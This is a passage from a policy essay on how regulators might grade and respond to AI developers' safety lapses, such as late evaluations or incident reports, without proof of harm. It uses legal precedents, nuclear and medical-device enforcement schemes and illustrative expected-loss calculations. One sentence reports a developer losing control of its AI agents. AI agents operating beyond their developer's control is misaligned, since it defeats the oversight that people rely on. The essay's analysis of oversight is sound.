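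The Court was stricter in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses a service that compared customers' names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The service compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. A dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because the service had flagged him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, claiming mainly that TransUnion had not followed reasonable procedures to keep its files accurate. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

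The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people had standing on the main claim. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about those 1,853 to other businesses during the seven months in question. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but both sides agreed that TransUnion had not sent their reports to any potential creditor in that period. The Court compared these files to an insulting letter that someone writes and leaves in a desk drawer.

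The 6,332 replied that they had at least faced a risk that TransUnion would send out the alerts. The Court said that a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial enough, but cannot by itself support a claim for damages. It gave the example of a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue him if he hits her car, but not if she gets home safely.

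Most people exposed to an untested model are in that woman's position. Waiting to see what happens is reasonable when a victim can sue afterwards and the defendant can pay, but much less so when a catastrophe could kill the potential plaintiffs or cost more than the developer owns. Even on the road, police can fine a reckless driver who hits nobody.

The class also complained that TransUnion had sent them the alerts in a separate mailing without the required summary of their rights. All except Ramirez lost on this point because nobody had shown that any other class member had opened the letters. The Court said this differed from cases about laws that entitle every member of the public to certain information. California's SB 53 is arguably such a law, since it requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. But the Court also required the lack of information to have had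 some adverse effect, and only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties.

### Small losses and fears in Europe

Even people with a real injury may have too little at stake to sue. In *Lloyd v Google LLC* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered a claim that Google had secretly tracked iPhone users in 2011 and 2012 to help advertisers target them. Richard Lloyd wanted to represent more than four million people and suggested £750 for each, or about £3 billion in total. He asked for a uniform sum because he could not represent them all in one claim if the court had to assess each person's loss separately.

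The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Lloyd's claim against Google. According to its press summary, *Lloyd (Respondent) v Google LLC (Appellant)* (2021), the statute allowed compensation for financial loss or distress caused by unlawful use of data, but not for the unlawful use itself. Lloyd could have asked the court to decide first whether Google broke the law and let individuals claim afterwards. He had not proposed this, "doubtless" because proving each person's loss would have made the case uneconomic. Many small losses can therefore go uncompensated even if their total is large.

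EU law also requires damage, but a small amount is enough. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a man whom an Austrian address broker had linked to a political party by statistical inference. The company never shared the inference, but the man was upset and asked for €1,000. Austrian courts ordered the company to stop processing the data but refused him the money because his feelings were not serious enough.

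The Court of Justice held that the claimant had to prove an infringement, some damage and a causal link between them. The damage did not have to be serious, partly because different courts would set a threshold of seriousness at different levels. Nuclear inspectors were similarly inconsistent in applying "more than minor". This inconsistency is a good argument against using seriousness to decide whether there was a violation at all, but a weaker one against using it to set priorities or penalties, because someone has to rank the cases anyway.

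Fear of harm might also count as prejudice. A pension administrator posted the annual benefit statements of hundreds of police officers to out-of-date addresses, and the officers said they feared strangers would misuse the information. In *Farley and others v Paymaster trading as Equiniti* (2025), the Court of Appeal in England held that the officers did not have to show that anyone had read the statements. According to Travers Smith's *No seriousness threshold for data protection claims*, the court also rejected a seriousness threshold but required a fear to be "well-founded". The administrator appealed on the threshold question, and the UK Supreme Court heard the case on 7 and 8 October 2026, according to the court's *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited*. Its decision could bring a threshold back.

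Public fear would be a poor measure of how serious an AI lapse was. The people at risk usually don't know about it, and if they do, their anxiety probably depends more on news coverage than on the model. Their accounts of that anxiety can also be uniform. In *Farley*, about 85 claimants used the same phrase about fraudulent applications for documents, and 82 said they were "baffled and frustrated". The Court of Appeal thought the lawyers had probably drafted these statements, but it refused to dismiss the claims as incredible without hearing from the claimants, which a regulator could not do with millions of people.

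### Lost chances and shared causes

Some courts put a value on risk after an injury, but the House of Lords declined to do so, by three votes to two, in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor in England had wrongly told a patient that a lump was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by about nine months and reduced his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. His claim failed because his chance had been below 50% even with prompt treatment, so he could not show that prompt treatment would probably have cured him.

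Massachusetts's highest court took the opposite view in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), about a doctor who failed to diagnose stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time of the mistake and valued the full loss at $875,000. The award for the lost chance was 37.5% of that, or about $328,000. This approach avoids the odd result that a doctor owes nothing for taking away a 42% chance of survival but full damages for taking away a 52% chance.

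The same reasoning suggests that a regulator should not ignore a lapse just because it probably made no difference. But courts could use percentages in these cases because doctors have followed thousands of similar patients, and there is no comparable record for models released without a biological-weapons evaluation. Both patients also already had cancer, whereas the regulator usually has to act before any attack.

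Courts have also relaxed the usual rules when several companies may have caused one injury. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos dust at several jobs and could not prove which exposure had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held each employer liable if it had wrongly and materially increased the risk. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she could not tell which company had made the doses her mother took. Each company's liability would depend on its share of the market.

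An AI developer therefore shouldn't escape responsibility merely because an attacker also used a textbook or a competitor's model. Market share would be a bad way to divide the blame, because models differ far more than batches of the same drug. A small company's model might give an attacker all the useful help, while a popular one refuses every request. A regulator that is only judging the lapse can often avoid dividing the blame by asking how much this developer added to the risk, given what an attacker could already use.

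When a lapse destroys the evidence, courts may accept less exact proof. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the US Supreme Court let workers estimate their unpaid hours because their employer had not kept proper records. In *TransUnion*, the Court cited an older case for the principle that if a party offers weak evidence when it could offer strong evidence, this raises the suspicion that the strong evidence would have hurt its case. That principle counted against the plaintiffs, whose lawyers could have contacted the 6,332 people and asked what had happened to them. In an AI case it would usually count against the developer, which holds most of the evidence.

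### Why a regulator doesn't need a victim

Several decisions that limit private lawsuits explicitly leave room for public enforcement. In *TransUnion*, the majority reasoned that private plaintiffs "are not accountable to the people" and that deciding how aggressively to enforce the law is the executive's job. That reasoning supports leaving general compliance to public officials, so it would be odd to use it to stop those officials from enforcing the law. In *Österreichische Post*, the Court of Justice of the European Union observed that fines under the data-protection law are "not conditional on the existence of individual damage".

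Google's iPhone case shows the difference. As the UK Supreme Court noted, Google agreed in 2012 to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $22.5 million over the same alleged tracking for which Lloyd later failed to win damages. In 2013 the company agreed to pay another $17 million to settle claims by the attorneys general of 37 states and the District of Columbia. None of these authorities had to assess the distress of each of the millions of people affected.

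On 4 June 2026, in *Sripetch v. SEC*, the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the Securities and Exchange Commission can make a defendant give up unlawful profits (disgorgement) without proving that investors lost money. The Court relied on traditional principles of equity, which do not require a financial loss (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). Some lower courts had required such a loss (Lowenstein Sandler, *Supreme Court Confirms SEC Can Obtain Disgorgement Without Proving Investor Loss*).

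A developer's gain may be easier to measure than the public's loss. Suppose an evaluation would have delayed a release by five days, and the model earned a profit of $400,000 a day. The developer gained up to $2 million by skipping the evaluation, but perhaps less, because some customers would have bought access five days later. SB 53 provides for penalties but not for the return of profits, so a regulator would need another law to recover the money. A company can also gain a lot from a harmless lapse or little from a dangerous one, so the gain is better evidence of the developer's motive than of the danger.

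Federal standing rules also don't bind state courts, where a state attorney general can sue under state law. California's public-nuisance claim against OpenAI, for instance, is about potential harm to the public rather than one person's loss.

Regulators still face limits. A statute may require harm before a regulator can respond in a particular way, as the new American banking rule does. California's courts will need some evidence of "severity" before they set a penalty. In *Sripetch*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately to ask whether defendants facing disgorgement now have a right to a jury trial, which could slow such cases. The courts' doubts about weak evidence apply equally to regulators. An official who doesn't have to find a victim should still have to explain how the lapse could have led to harm and support each step of that explanation.

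### An expected-loss estimate

One way to explain those steps is to estimate the expected loss, which is the average loss over many similar lapses. Every number in the following example is invented. Suppose that:

- there is a 2% chance that the model is over a capability threshold;
- the skipped test would catch 80% of models that are over it;
- a dangerous model that nobody catches has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss;
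- the loss would be $1 billion.

The expected cost of skipping the test is

0.02 × 0.80 × 0.01 × $1,000,000,000 = $160,000 a year

If 1,000 developers all skip the same test on similar models, on average 20 of the models will be over the threshold. The test would have caught 16 of them and missed four, so only the 16 count against the lapse. Each of the 16 has a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 billion loss, so the expected loss is $160 million a year for the whole group, or $160,000 per developer. This assumes that a developer who catches a dangerous model adds safeguards that remove the risk completely. If the safeguards removed only half the risk, the expected loss from skipping the test would be half as much.

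Each of these lapses has a 1 in 6,250 chance of leading to a loss within a year. A regulator that had to show that harm was likely would dismiss every case, even though the lapses together cost $160 million a year.

If the developer runs the test three days late instead of skipping it, the expected cost is $160,000 × 3/365, or about $1,300. This assumes that the risk is constant over the year and that the developer adds the missing safeguards as soon as it sees a bad result.

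Experts would probably find the 2% and the 1% the hardest inputs to estimate. The table shows what happens if both are ten times too high or ten times too low.

| Lapse | Both inputs ten times lower | Central estimate | Both inputs ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test three days late | $13 | $1,300 | $130,000 |
| Test 60 days late | $260 | $26,000 | $2.6 million |
| Test skipped for a year | $1,600 | $160,000 | $16 million |

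### What the ranking can support

For any one model, skipping the test for a year causes about 120 times as much expected harm as running it three days late. This ratio is the same in every column because both calculations use the same uncertain inputs, which cancel out. The regulator can therefore rank these lapses without knowing how dangerous the model is.

A regulator can also compare lapses that differ in only one input. If one skipped test would have caught 80% of dangerous models and another only 20% of the same models, skipping the second added a quarter as much expected harm.

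The ranking is unreliable when the uncertain inputs differ. If a similar calculation for a skipped hacking test gives $500,000 a year, the regulator shouldn't conclude that this lapse was three times as bad as skipping the biological test, because a tenfold error in either calculation could easily reverse the order. For the same reason, the regulator shouldn't compare two companies using numbers that each chose for itself.

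The estimate is an even weaker basis for the amount of a fine, because the range for a skipped test runs from $1,600 to $16 million. The central estimate may also differ from the average. Suppose each of the two uncertain inputs is equally likely to be a tenth of its central figure, equal to it or ten times as large, and that the errors are unrelated. The average of 0.1, 1 and 10 is 3.7, so the expected loss is 3.7 × 3.7 times the central estimate, or about $2.2 million. Most of that expected loss comes from the chance that both central figures are ten times too low. A developer that presents only its best guess can therefore understate the risk considerably without lying about any number.

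Timing can also change the ranking. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't take them back after a bad result, and anyone with a copy can keep using the model without safeguards. Running the test three days late may then be almost as harmful as skipping it. If attackers rush to try a new model in its first week, a three-day lapse at release is also worse than one in the middle of the year.

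A regulator can use such an estimate to decide which cases to investigate first, especially if it publishes the inputs and lets outsiders challenge them. The estimate also shows which facts would be most useful to find. In this case, the regulator would learn much more about the 2% from running the skipped test than from any argument about it.

### Substitutes for measured harm

A regulator can also measure something closer to the lapse than a possible disaster. There are four main candidates, each with a serious weakness.

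The value of the lost information is how much the developer would have learned from the skipped test. To calculate it in the invented example, the regulator also needs the test's false alarm rate. Suppose the test wrongly flags 5% of safe models. Before the test, there is a 2% chance that the model is over the threshold. A reassuring result would reduce that to about 0.4%, and a worrying one would raise it to about 25%. If the developer had already run two similar tests on the same version, another result would have changed the probability much less.

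This measure doesn't require a guess about attackers, and a regulator can use it on the day it learns of the lapse. One objection is that a test can provide a lot of unimportant information. A test of how well a model writes spam might change people's beliefs as much as a test for a catastrophic danger. A regulator can partly meet this objection by using the measure only for dangers that the law lists as catastrophic. The developer could also argue that the result had no value because it would not have changed the decision, which leads back to the prejudice test.

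Another substitute is the erosion of a safety margin, the gap that a developer leaves between its normal operation and the point of danger. Suppose a framework requires a test every three months and stronger safeguards once a model scores 50%. The last score was 20%, and scores have been rising by five points a month. A test on time would probably give about 35%, a margin of 15 points. If the developer waits five months, the score will probably be about 45%, a margin of five points. The two-month delay would then have used up about two-thirds of the 15-point margin, even though the model never crossed the threshold.

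This is useful for late tests because it separates a delay when scores are far from the threshold from an equal delay when they are close. But it assumes that scores rise steadily, and a new training method could raise them by 20 points at once. Test points also don't measure danger in equal steps, so the last five before a threshold may matter more or less than the first five. Developers set their own margins, so regulators need a common reference point, as they do for capability tiers.

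Population-level statistics can show that a group was harmed without showing which members were. Hausfeld's *Key takeaways from the historic Dr. Kent vs Apple judgment* describes how a British tribunal calculated what iPhone and iPad users had lost through Apple's App Store commissions. The tribunal decided that Apple should have charged 17.5% for distributing apps, instead of up to 30%, and that consumers had borne half of the overcharge. On a £10 app with a 30% commission, the overcharge would be £1.25 and the buyer's share about 63p. Apple owed everyone in the claim a total of about £1.5 billion, including interest. Unlike Lloyd, the claimant could use a special procedure for competition cases, so nobody had to assess each buyer's loss.

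Catastrophes are too rare for an AI regulator to make a similar comparison between models that developers tested late and models that they tested on time. Suppose serious misuse affects 1% of models a year and a skipped test doubles that to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the regulator would need about 2,300 models in each group. The few companies that these laws cover won't release that many for a very long time. Developers that skip tests may also be careless in other ways, and the regulator would wrongly attribute the harm from that carelessness to the skipped tests.

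Statistics would work better for frequent, smaller events, such as users getting past a model's safeguards. A regulator could check whether more of these events occur when tests are late, and treat the result as indirect evidence about larger dangers. But it would have to assume that the same weaknesses cause both, which may be wrong. For example, a model that is easy to trick into writing insults can still contain very little information about biological weapons.

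Finally, a regulator can presume prejudice when experience suggests that a type of lapse usually does harm that is hard to prove. Libel law has long presumed harm in this way. In *TransUnion*, the US Supreme Court explained that courts generally presume that publishing a libel harms its victim, even if the damage can't be quantified. But the Court distinguished harm that has happened and is hard to measure from a mere risk of harm.

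By that reasoning, the presumption suits a false statement in a published system card better than a skipped test. Readers have probably already relied on the statement, though nobody can tell how many did or how much it harmed them. A skipped test may have had no effect outside the company. The main objection is that the presumption can be false, and a regulator that presumes prejudice for every lapse can no longer tell a trivial one from a dangerous one. Letting the developer rebut the presumption by rerunning the test would correct some of these mistakes.

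## Lapses that matter without proof of harm

A developer can rebut a presumption of prejudice by showing that its lapse did no damage. For some lapses, however, a regulator has good reason to act before anyone settles that point, and sometimes even after the developer has proved it. Four features of a lapse can justify this:

- it kept the regulator from seeing something it needed to see;
- someone committed it deliberately or concealed it;
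- the developer had made the same mistake before;
- it shows that a control the developer was supposed to have doesn't exist.

These features matter because they affect how far a regulator can trust the developer's records, including the ones that would show how dangerous the model was. The features themselves reveal little about that danger.

### Errors that courts correct without asking about the outcome

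In *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court gave three broad reasons for treating an error as structural, which means correcting it without proof that it changed the result.

One reason not to require proof of harm is that the broken rule may protect something other than an accurate verdict. Defendants have a right to represent themselves even though this usually makes a conviction more likely, so it would make no sense to ask whether denying them that right hurt their chances. Another reason is that the effects may be "simply too hard to measure". If a judge wrongly denies a defendant the lawyer he chose, nobody can work out how the trial would have gone with that lawyer. Finally, some errors always make a trial unfair, such as failing to provide a lawyer to a defendant who can't afford one.

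For AI, the most useful of these reasons is that a lapse's effect can be hard to measure. This applies to a promised outside review that never took place, but less to a skipped automated test that the developer can run later. The reason that a rule may protect something else fits the duty to publish risk assessments, because without publication outsiders lose the chance to check the company's reasoning, whether or not it was sound. Very few AI lapses would always make a release unsafe, though releasing a frontier model with no evaluation at all may almost always make the decision to release unreliable.

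*Weaver* shows that a defendant who raises a structural error late may have to prove harm. During two days of jury selection at Kentel Weaver's murder trial, potential jurors filled the courtroom and a court officer turned away everyone else, including Weaver's mother. His lawyer wrongly thought this was lawful and didn't object. Closing a courtroom without justification is a structural error, so if Weaver had objected at the trial and then appealed, he would generally have won a new trial. But he first complained five years after his conviction, arguing that his lawyer had been incompetent, so the Court required him to show prejudice. It assumed that showing the trial had been fundamentally unfair would also be enough, but he could show neither.

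The Court treated late complaints differently because a judge who hears an objection immediately can open the doors or explain why they are closed. Years later, witnesses have forgotten things and a new trial costs more. Similarly, an AI regulator that objects within a month to a missing outside review can have the developer carry out the review while the model is still in use. If the regulator has known about the lapse for two years without objecting, it should need stronger evidence that the lapse mattered. The delay should be counted only from when the regulator learned of the lapse, because otherwise a developer would benefit from hiding it.

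A structural error also doesn't have to lead to a drastic remedy. In an earlier case, where a hearing on evidence had been closed to the public, the Court ordered a new public hearing and required no new trial if the judge again admitted the same evidence. A regulator could similarly treat a missing review as serious without proof of harm and still order only that the review take place.

The structural-error rule protects individuals from the state, whereas an AI regulator would use it against a private company. This is a good reason to rely on the rule mainly for investigations and corrective orders, and to ask for more evidence before imposing a large fine.

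### Keeping the regulator in the dark

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, already acts on false information and missing reports without showing that they added risk. It handles them through traditional enforcement, a separate track that runs alongside the colour bands and also covers wilful violations and violations that cause actual harm.

In *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, the agency's chairman, Wright, voted for a version of the policy that explains how this works. The current policy took effect on 27 February 2026, and the list of changes in NRC (2026) does not mention abolishing the separate track. Staff assign each violation a severity level from I, the most serious, to IV, and anything less serious is a minor violation.

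When a violation interferes with a specific NRC decision, such as whether to grant a licence, staff consider what the agency would have decided otherwise. If company officials were involved and the decision would probably have been different, the violation is typically at least level III. If the decision would probably have been the same, it is typically level IV. This is a prejudice test applied to the regulator's decision instead of the company's. A violation that made no difference to the decision is still more than minor.

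Suppose a state office asks an AI developer whether it tested the final version of a model. An executive wrongly says yes, and the office closes its inquiry. If the office would otherwise have demanded new tests, the false answer is comparable to a level III violation. If the office was about to close the inquiry anyway because the company had withdrawn the model, the answer is closer to level IV.

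The NRC takes even accidental reporting failures seriously because many of its safety monitoring systems rely on complete, accurate and timely records. This reasoning applies more strongly to California, which has no inspectors inside AI companies and depends heavily on what developers publish or report. But a missing report doesn't automatically make the underlying event serious. NRC staff also consider why the failure happened and how senior the people involved were, and they may treat a late report more leniently than a missing one.

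Under another NRC rule, the agency will not normally cite a company for failing to report an event that the company didn't know about. It normally will if the company knew the facts but didn't realise that it had to report them. An AI regulator could easily adopt the same position on companies that knew the facts, since developers can afford lawyers to tell them what they must report. Excusing companies that didn't know about an event is riskier, because it could reward them for not looking. OpenAI reportedly learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control of its agents in July 2026. Under the NRC's approach, a developer in that position would not normally be cited for failing to report before it knew, but it might have broken a separate promise to monitor its agents.

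### Deliberate and concealed lapses

The NRC counts a violation as wilful if someone deliberately broke a requirement or falsified information, or showed "careless disregard" for requirements. Wilful violations are typically at least severity level III. To decide whether to raise the severity, staff consider the person's position, training and intent, the possible consequences of the violation, and any economic advantage from it.

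The late biological-weapons evaluation from earlier sections could fall anywhere on this range, even with the same model and the same nine-day delay. If an engineer mislabelled the early version of the model as final, the lapse would be an honest mistake. If the team had already confused versions twice and still had nobody checking the labels, it might be careless disregard. If an executive knew that the test was unfinished and approved the release to beat a competitor, it was deliberate.

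The two lapses should be graded differently even though the public faced the same danger, because intent helps predict what the company will do next. A better labelling system should prevent the engineer's mistake from happening again, but it won't stop an executive who is willing to ignore the test. Concealment is a further concern because a company that hid one bad score may have hidden others. Once a regulator discovers that a developer altered an evaluation log, it can no longer rely on the developer's other logs, even if the true score turns out to be harmless.

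Critics could reply that intent is hard to prove and that emphasising it teaches employees to put less in writing. Including careless disregard as well as intent partly solves the problem of proof, because a release form with the test result left blank can be enough evidence without a message in which an executive admits to breaking the rules. The problem of employees writing less down is harder to solve, and it is one reason for regulators to treat missing records as a lapse in their own right.

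Companies also need a reason to report wrongdoing by their own staff. The NRC can decline to issue a formal citation for a wilful violation if the company found and promptly disclosed it, a low-level employee acted without management's involvement, and the company responded firmly. The head of the NRC's enforcement office must approve this. A minor violation should be treated as more than minor if the company wilfully refuses to correct it within a reasonable time.

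One event can lead to action on both of the NRC's tracks. If a worker deliberately skips part of a repair and a pump later fails, staff can assign a severity level to the worker's conduct and a colour to the pump failure. The colour may inform the severity level but should not depend on it. An AI regulator would benefit from the same separation. Otherwise it might overstate a model's danger because the developer lied about the model, or excuse the lie because the model was safe.

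### Grading repetition and missing controls

Medical-device regulators have a simple way to combine repetition and missing controls with a rough judgement of importance. It comes from the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), a voluntary group of regulators and industry representatives. Under GHTF's *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012), an auditor gives each failure to meet a requirement a grade from 1 to 5:

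1. Start with 3 if the requirement directly influences the safety or performance of devices, as controls on design and manufacturing do. Start with 1 if the influence is indirect, as it is for management reviews and staff training.
2. Add 1 if the auditor found a failure under the same part of the standard in either of the last two audits that covered it.
3. Add 1 if the company has no documented procedure for meeting the requirement.
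4. Add 1 if the failure led the company to release a device that did not meet its requirements.
5. If the total is 6, record it as 5.

For example, a company that has no record of one quarterly management review scores 1. Another company has no procedure for verifying design changes, has failed under the same part of the standard before, and has sold a device with unverified changes. It scores 6, which the auditor records as 5.

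A failure can count as a repeat even if it differs from the earlier one. If a company fails to validate its sterilisation process and later fails to validate its plastic moulding, the second failure is a repeat because both involve validating a process. For traditional enforcement, NRC staff instead call a violation repetitive if the company's correction of an earlier violation should reasonably have prevented it. They typically look back two years, or over the period between the last two inspections if that is longer.

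The two rules could give different results for a developer that runs a hacking test behind schedule in March and a biology test behind schedule in September. Under the GHTF rule, the second lapse would probably count as a repeat because both tests belong to the same process. Under the NRC's rule, that depends on whether the developer's correction in March should have covered every test or only the hacking one. The NRC's rule is fairer and reveals more about why the lapse recurred, but it requires the regulator to judge how thorough the earlier correction should have been.

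A regulator should compare the number of lapses with the number of times the developer could have made the same mistake. Two late tests out of 40 are a 5% failure rate, while two out of four are a 50% rate. If the regulator counted only the lapses, a company that tests often could look worse than one that rarely tests.

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), whose auditors send their results to regulators in several countries, later adopted the scheme with two useful changes, set out in its *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021). Auditors now add the point for a missing procedure only if the company failed both to document the procedure and to do what the requirement demanded, because people can do undocumented work correctly and can ignore a documented procedure. Auditors should also not record a repeat while the company is carrying out an agreed correction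 on schedule. The second change would suit an AI developer that needs several months to build a system for tracking model versions.

The GHTF scheme also covers rules that a company has set for itself. In one example, a manufacturer skips a yearly revalidation of a moulding process that its own procedure requires. The process hasn't changed, the international standard doesn't require annual checks, and there is no apparent safety problem, so the auditor starts at 1. In another example, the manufacturer skips one of the quarterly checks of its sterilisation radiation dose required by a standard it has adopted. The auditor starts at 3, because those checks are meant to ensure that products are sterile.

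This distinction could help an attorney general decide which failures to keep demanding promises deserve a low penalty. For example, a developer that promises weekly tests but misses one while the model is unchanged would get a low penalty.

### Two AI lapses on the medical-device scale

Suppose an AI regulator gives evaluations and incident reports a starting grade of 3. GHTF supports that grade for incident reports, because it treats failing to tell a regulator about harm from a device as having a direct effect.

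In the first lapse, the developer ran the biological-weapons evaluation nine days after releasing the final version of the model. It has a written procedure and had never missed this kind of test before. In the second, an incident report reached the state after 20 days, when the law allows 15. The developer has no procedure for identifying reportable incidents, and it also missed the deadline last year.

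| Step | Late evaluation | Late incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 3 | 3 |
| Repeated | 0 | +1 |
| No procedure, and requirement not met | 0 | +1 |
| Product released without meeting requirements | +1 | 0 |
| Grade | 4 | 5 |

Adding a point for releasing the model follows one of GHTF's own examples, which also gets a 4. In that example, a company ships a device to five customers with no evidence that it had validated the design.

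Many people would consider the late evaluation more dangerous than the late report, and they could be right. The late report gets a higher grade because two of the three possible additions concern weaknesses in the organisation. The same report from a developer with a proper procedure and a clean record would have scored 3.

The scale leaves out a lot. The late evaluation gets a 4 whether the delay lasted an hour or nine days, whether the eventual score is harmless or alarming, and whether an engineer forgot the test or an executive cancelled it. The points are also somewhat arbitrary, since nothing proves that a repeated failure is exactly as bad as releasing a faulty product.

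These weaknesses would be serious if a regulator used the grade to set a fine. But GHTF designed the scheme so that regulators could exchange audit results, and left each regulator to decide what to do with the grades. GHTF deliberately did not include an overall grade for an audit, and a company can't lower a grade by fixing the problem afterwards. For an AI regulator, the main advantage is that an auditor can assign a grade on the first day, without estimating how many people might build a weapon. The regulator could use the grade, alongside a separate record of intent and danger, to help decide which lapses to investigate first.

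### Whether small deviations foretell disasters

Regulators often justify their attention to small lapses by claiming that such lapses are early warnings of disaster. The best-known support for this claim is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had seen heat damage to O-rings as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. As more flights returned with damage, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable, kept flying and came to expect damage that had once surprised them. Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance".

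Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had largely followed the rules, including the procedures for accepting a known risk, though people sometimes cite her book to show that breaking rules leads to disaster. A reviewer checking only for compliance might have found little wrong. Similarly, an AI developer could raise its warning level whenever a new model exceeds it, get a committee's approval each time, and perhaps commit no lapse. A regulator that takes Vaughan's argument seriously should therefore examine approved exceptions as well as violations. However, her evidence is one disaster studied in hindsight, and other organisations may have tolerated similar anomalies for years without an accident.

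An older argument relies on the ratio of minor accidents to serious ones. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents, concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. Safety managers draw this as a triangle and often infer that reducing the incidents at the bottom will reduce the deaths at the top.

Yorio and Moore summarise the criticism of Heinrich's ratio in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. His original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio, and a study of healthcare found no fixed ratio. Critics also argue that many deaths come without any earlier warning, and that minor and fatal accidents can have different causes. The evidence on causes is mixed, but if most of a factory's minor injuries are slips on wet floors, better mats could halve the total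 without making a boiler explosion any less likely.

Yorio and Moore then tested whether lesser incidents predict deaths at the same site. They used government records on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and compared each mine's incidents in one year with whether anyone died there the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. The table shows how much one extra incident multiplied the odds of a death the following year.

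| One extra incident | On its own | Allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 | No significant effect |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | No significant effect |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The figures in the last column are much smaller, largely because they are adjusted for hours worked, and mines where people work more hours have more accidents of every kind. Before the adjustment, mines with more than 100 lost or restricted workdays had about 17 times the odds of a death the next year as mines with none. After the adjustment, they had 2.7 times the odds.

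The study still gives some support to the idea of early warnings. Events without injuries predicted later deaths even after the adjustments, and ten more such events would raise the odds of a death by roughly a fifth. But many of these events were explosions, fires and roof falls, which are far more serious than a form filed late. The study also measured accidents, not rule violations.

In *Poor adherence to dust, noise and safety regulations predict injury rates in underground coal mines*, Friedman, Shannon and colleagues (2023) compared violations with injury rates, using annual records from American underground coal mines between 2000 and 2019. The average injury rate was 2.0% higher for every ten "significant and substantial" violations in a year, and 2.9% higher for each 10% increase in dust samples over the legal limit.

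The dust result is the most interesting for an AI regulator. Excess dust mainly damages miners' lungs over years, so it probably doesn't directly cause many broken bones. A plausible explanation is that mines with poor dust control are also badly managed in other ways. If so, a lapse in one area would be a reason to inspect another. But the association doesn't prove this, and inspectors may find more violations at a mine because they are investigating an injury there. The violations had also passed a test of seriousness, so the result is little evidence about trivial ones.

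Another problem with counting violations is that a citation can make a mine safer. *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management* (Yorio, Willmer and Haight, 2014) examined enforcement at American mines from 2003 to 2010. More enforcement predicted reductions in injuries ranging from negligible to 18%, and the kind of citation seemed to matter more than the number of citations or the size of the penalties. Friedman and colleagues found that injury rates also fell after deaths. Rates rose by 11.9% in a year when a miner died, then fell by 10.4% the next year, perhaps because the death made everyone more careful. A mine with a long list of old violations may therefore have improved since.

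In these studies, poor compliance and injuries tended to occur at the same workplaces, so small violations can help an inspector decide where to look. None shows that a particular small violation means a disaster is coming. Small lapses are even weaker evidence in AI, because nobody has comparable records of lapses and later harm, and a late system card may have nothing in common with a failure of biological safeguards. If the attorney general finds that a company has had several late reports, he has a good reason to ask for its evaluation logs, but he shouldn't present the late reports as evidence that the company nearly caused a catastrophe.

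### How small chances add up

A regulator can have a reason to worry about many small lapses even if none of them is a warning of anything. Suppose a developer misses 20 evaluations, on different models and for different dangers. For each, there is a 5% chance that the missing result would have shown a model crossing a capability threshold. A regulator that judges them one at a time may dismiss them all, because each is 95% likely to have hidden nothing. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one lapse hid a crossing is

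1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. The answer depends heavily on the invented 5%. With a 0.5% chance for each lapse, the total is only about 10%.

Independence is also a strong assumption, because the lapses may have something in common. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer has seriously underestimated its new training method. If it has, each missing test has a 41% chance of hiding a crossing, and if it hasn't, each has a 1% chance. Each lapse still has a 5% chance overall of hiding a crossing, but the probability that at least one did falls to 26%.

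In the most extreme case, either all 20 lapses hid a crossing or none did. This could happen if the 20 missing tests were equivalent checks of one model for one danger, because any crossing they hid would be the same one.

| How the lapses are related | Chance that at least one hid a crossing | Average number that did, if any did |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 1.6 |
| Possible shared weakness | 26% | 3.8 |
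| All or none | 5% | 20 |

In every row, an average of one lapse in 20 hides a crossing across many such developers. A shared weakness makes it less likely that a developer has any hidden crossings, but when it does, more of its tests are affected. A regulator that assumes independence would therefore overestimate the chance that something went wrong and underestimate how many tests would be affected if it did.

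A shared weakness also makes each rerun more informative. If the lapses are independent, running one missing test gives no information about the other 19. In the example with a possible shared weakness, finding one crossing raises the chance for each of the others from 5% to about 34%, and a clean result lowers it to about 3.5%. The regulator could first have the developer rerun a few tests, chosen from different models and dangers, and then require all 20 if any shows a crossing.

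## Deciding who classifies the lapse and what response follows

The first person to apply these tests to a lapse usually works for the developer. For example, an engineer might notice that a safety test ran on the wrong version of a model, and a manager then decides whether to note it in a file, make a public statement or call the lawyers. By the time an auditor or a state official hears about the lapse, if they ever do, the developer has already classified it.

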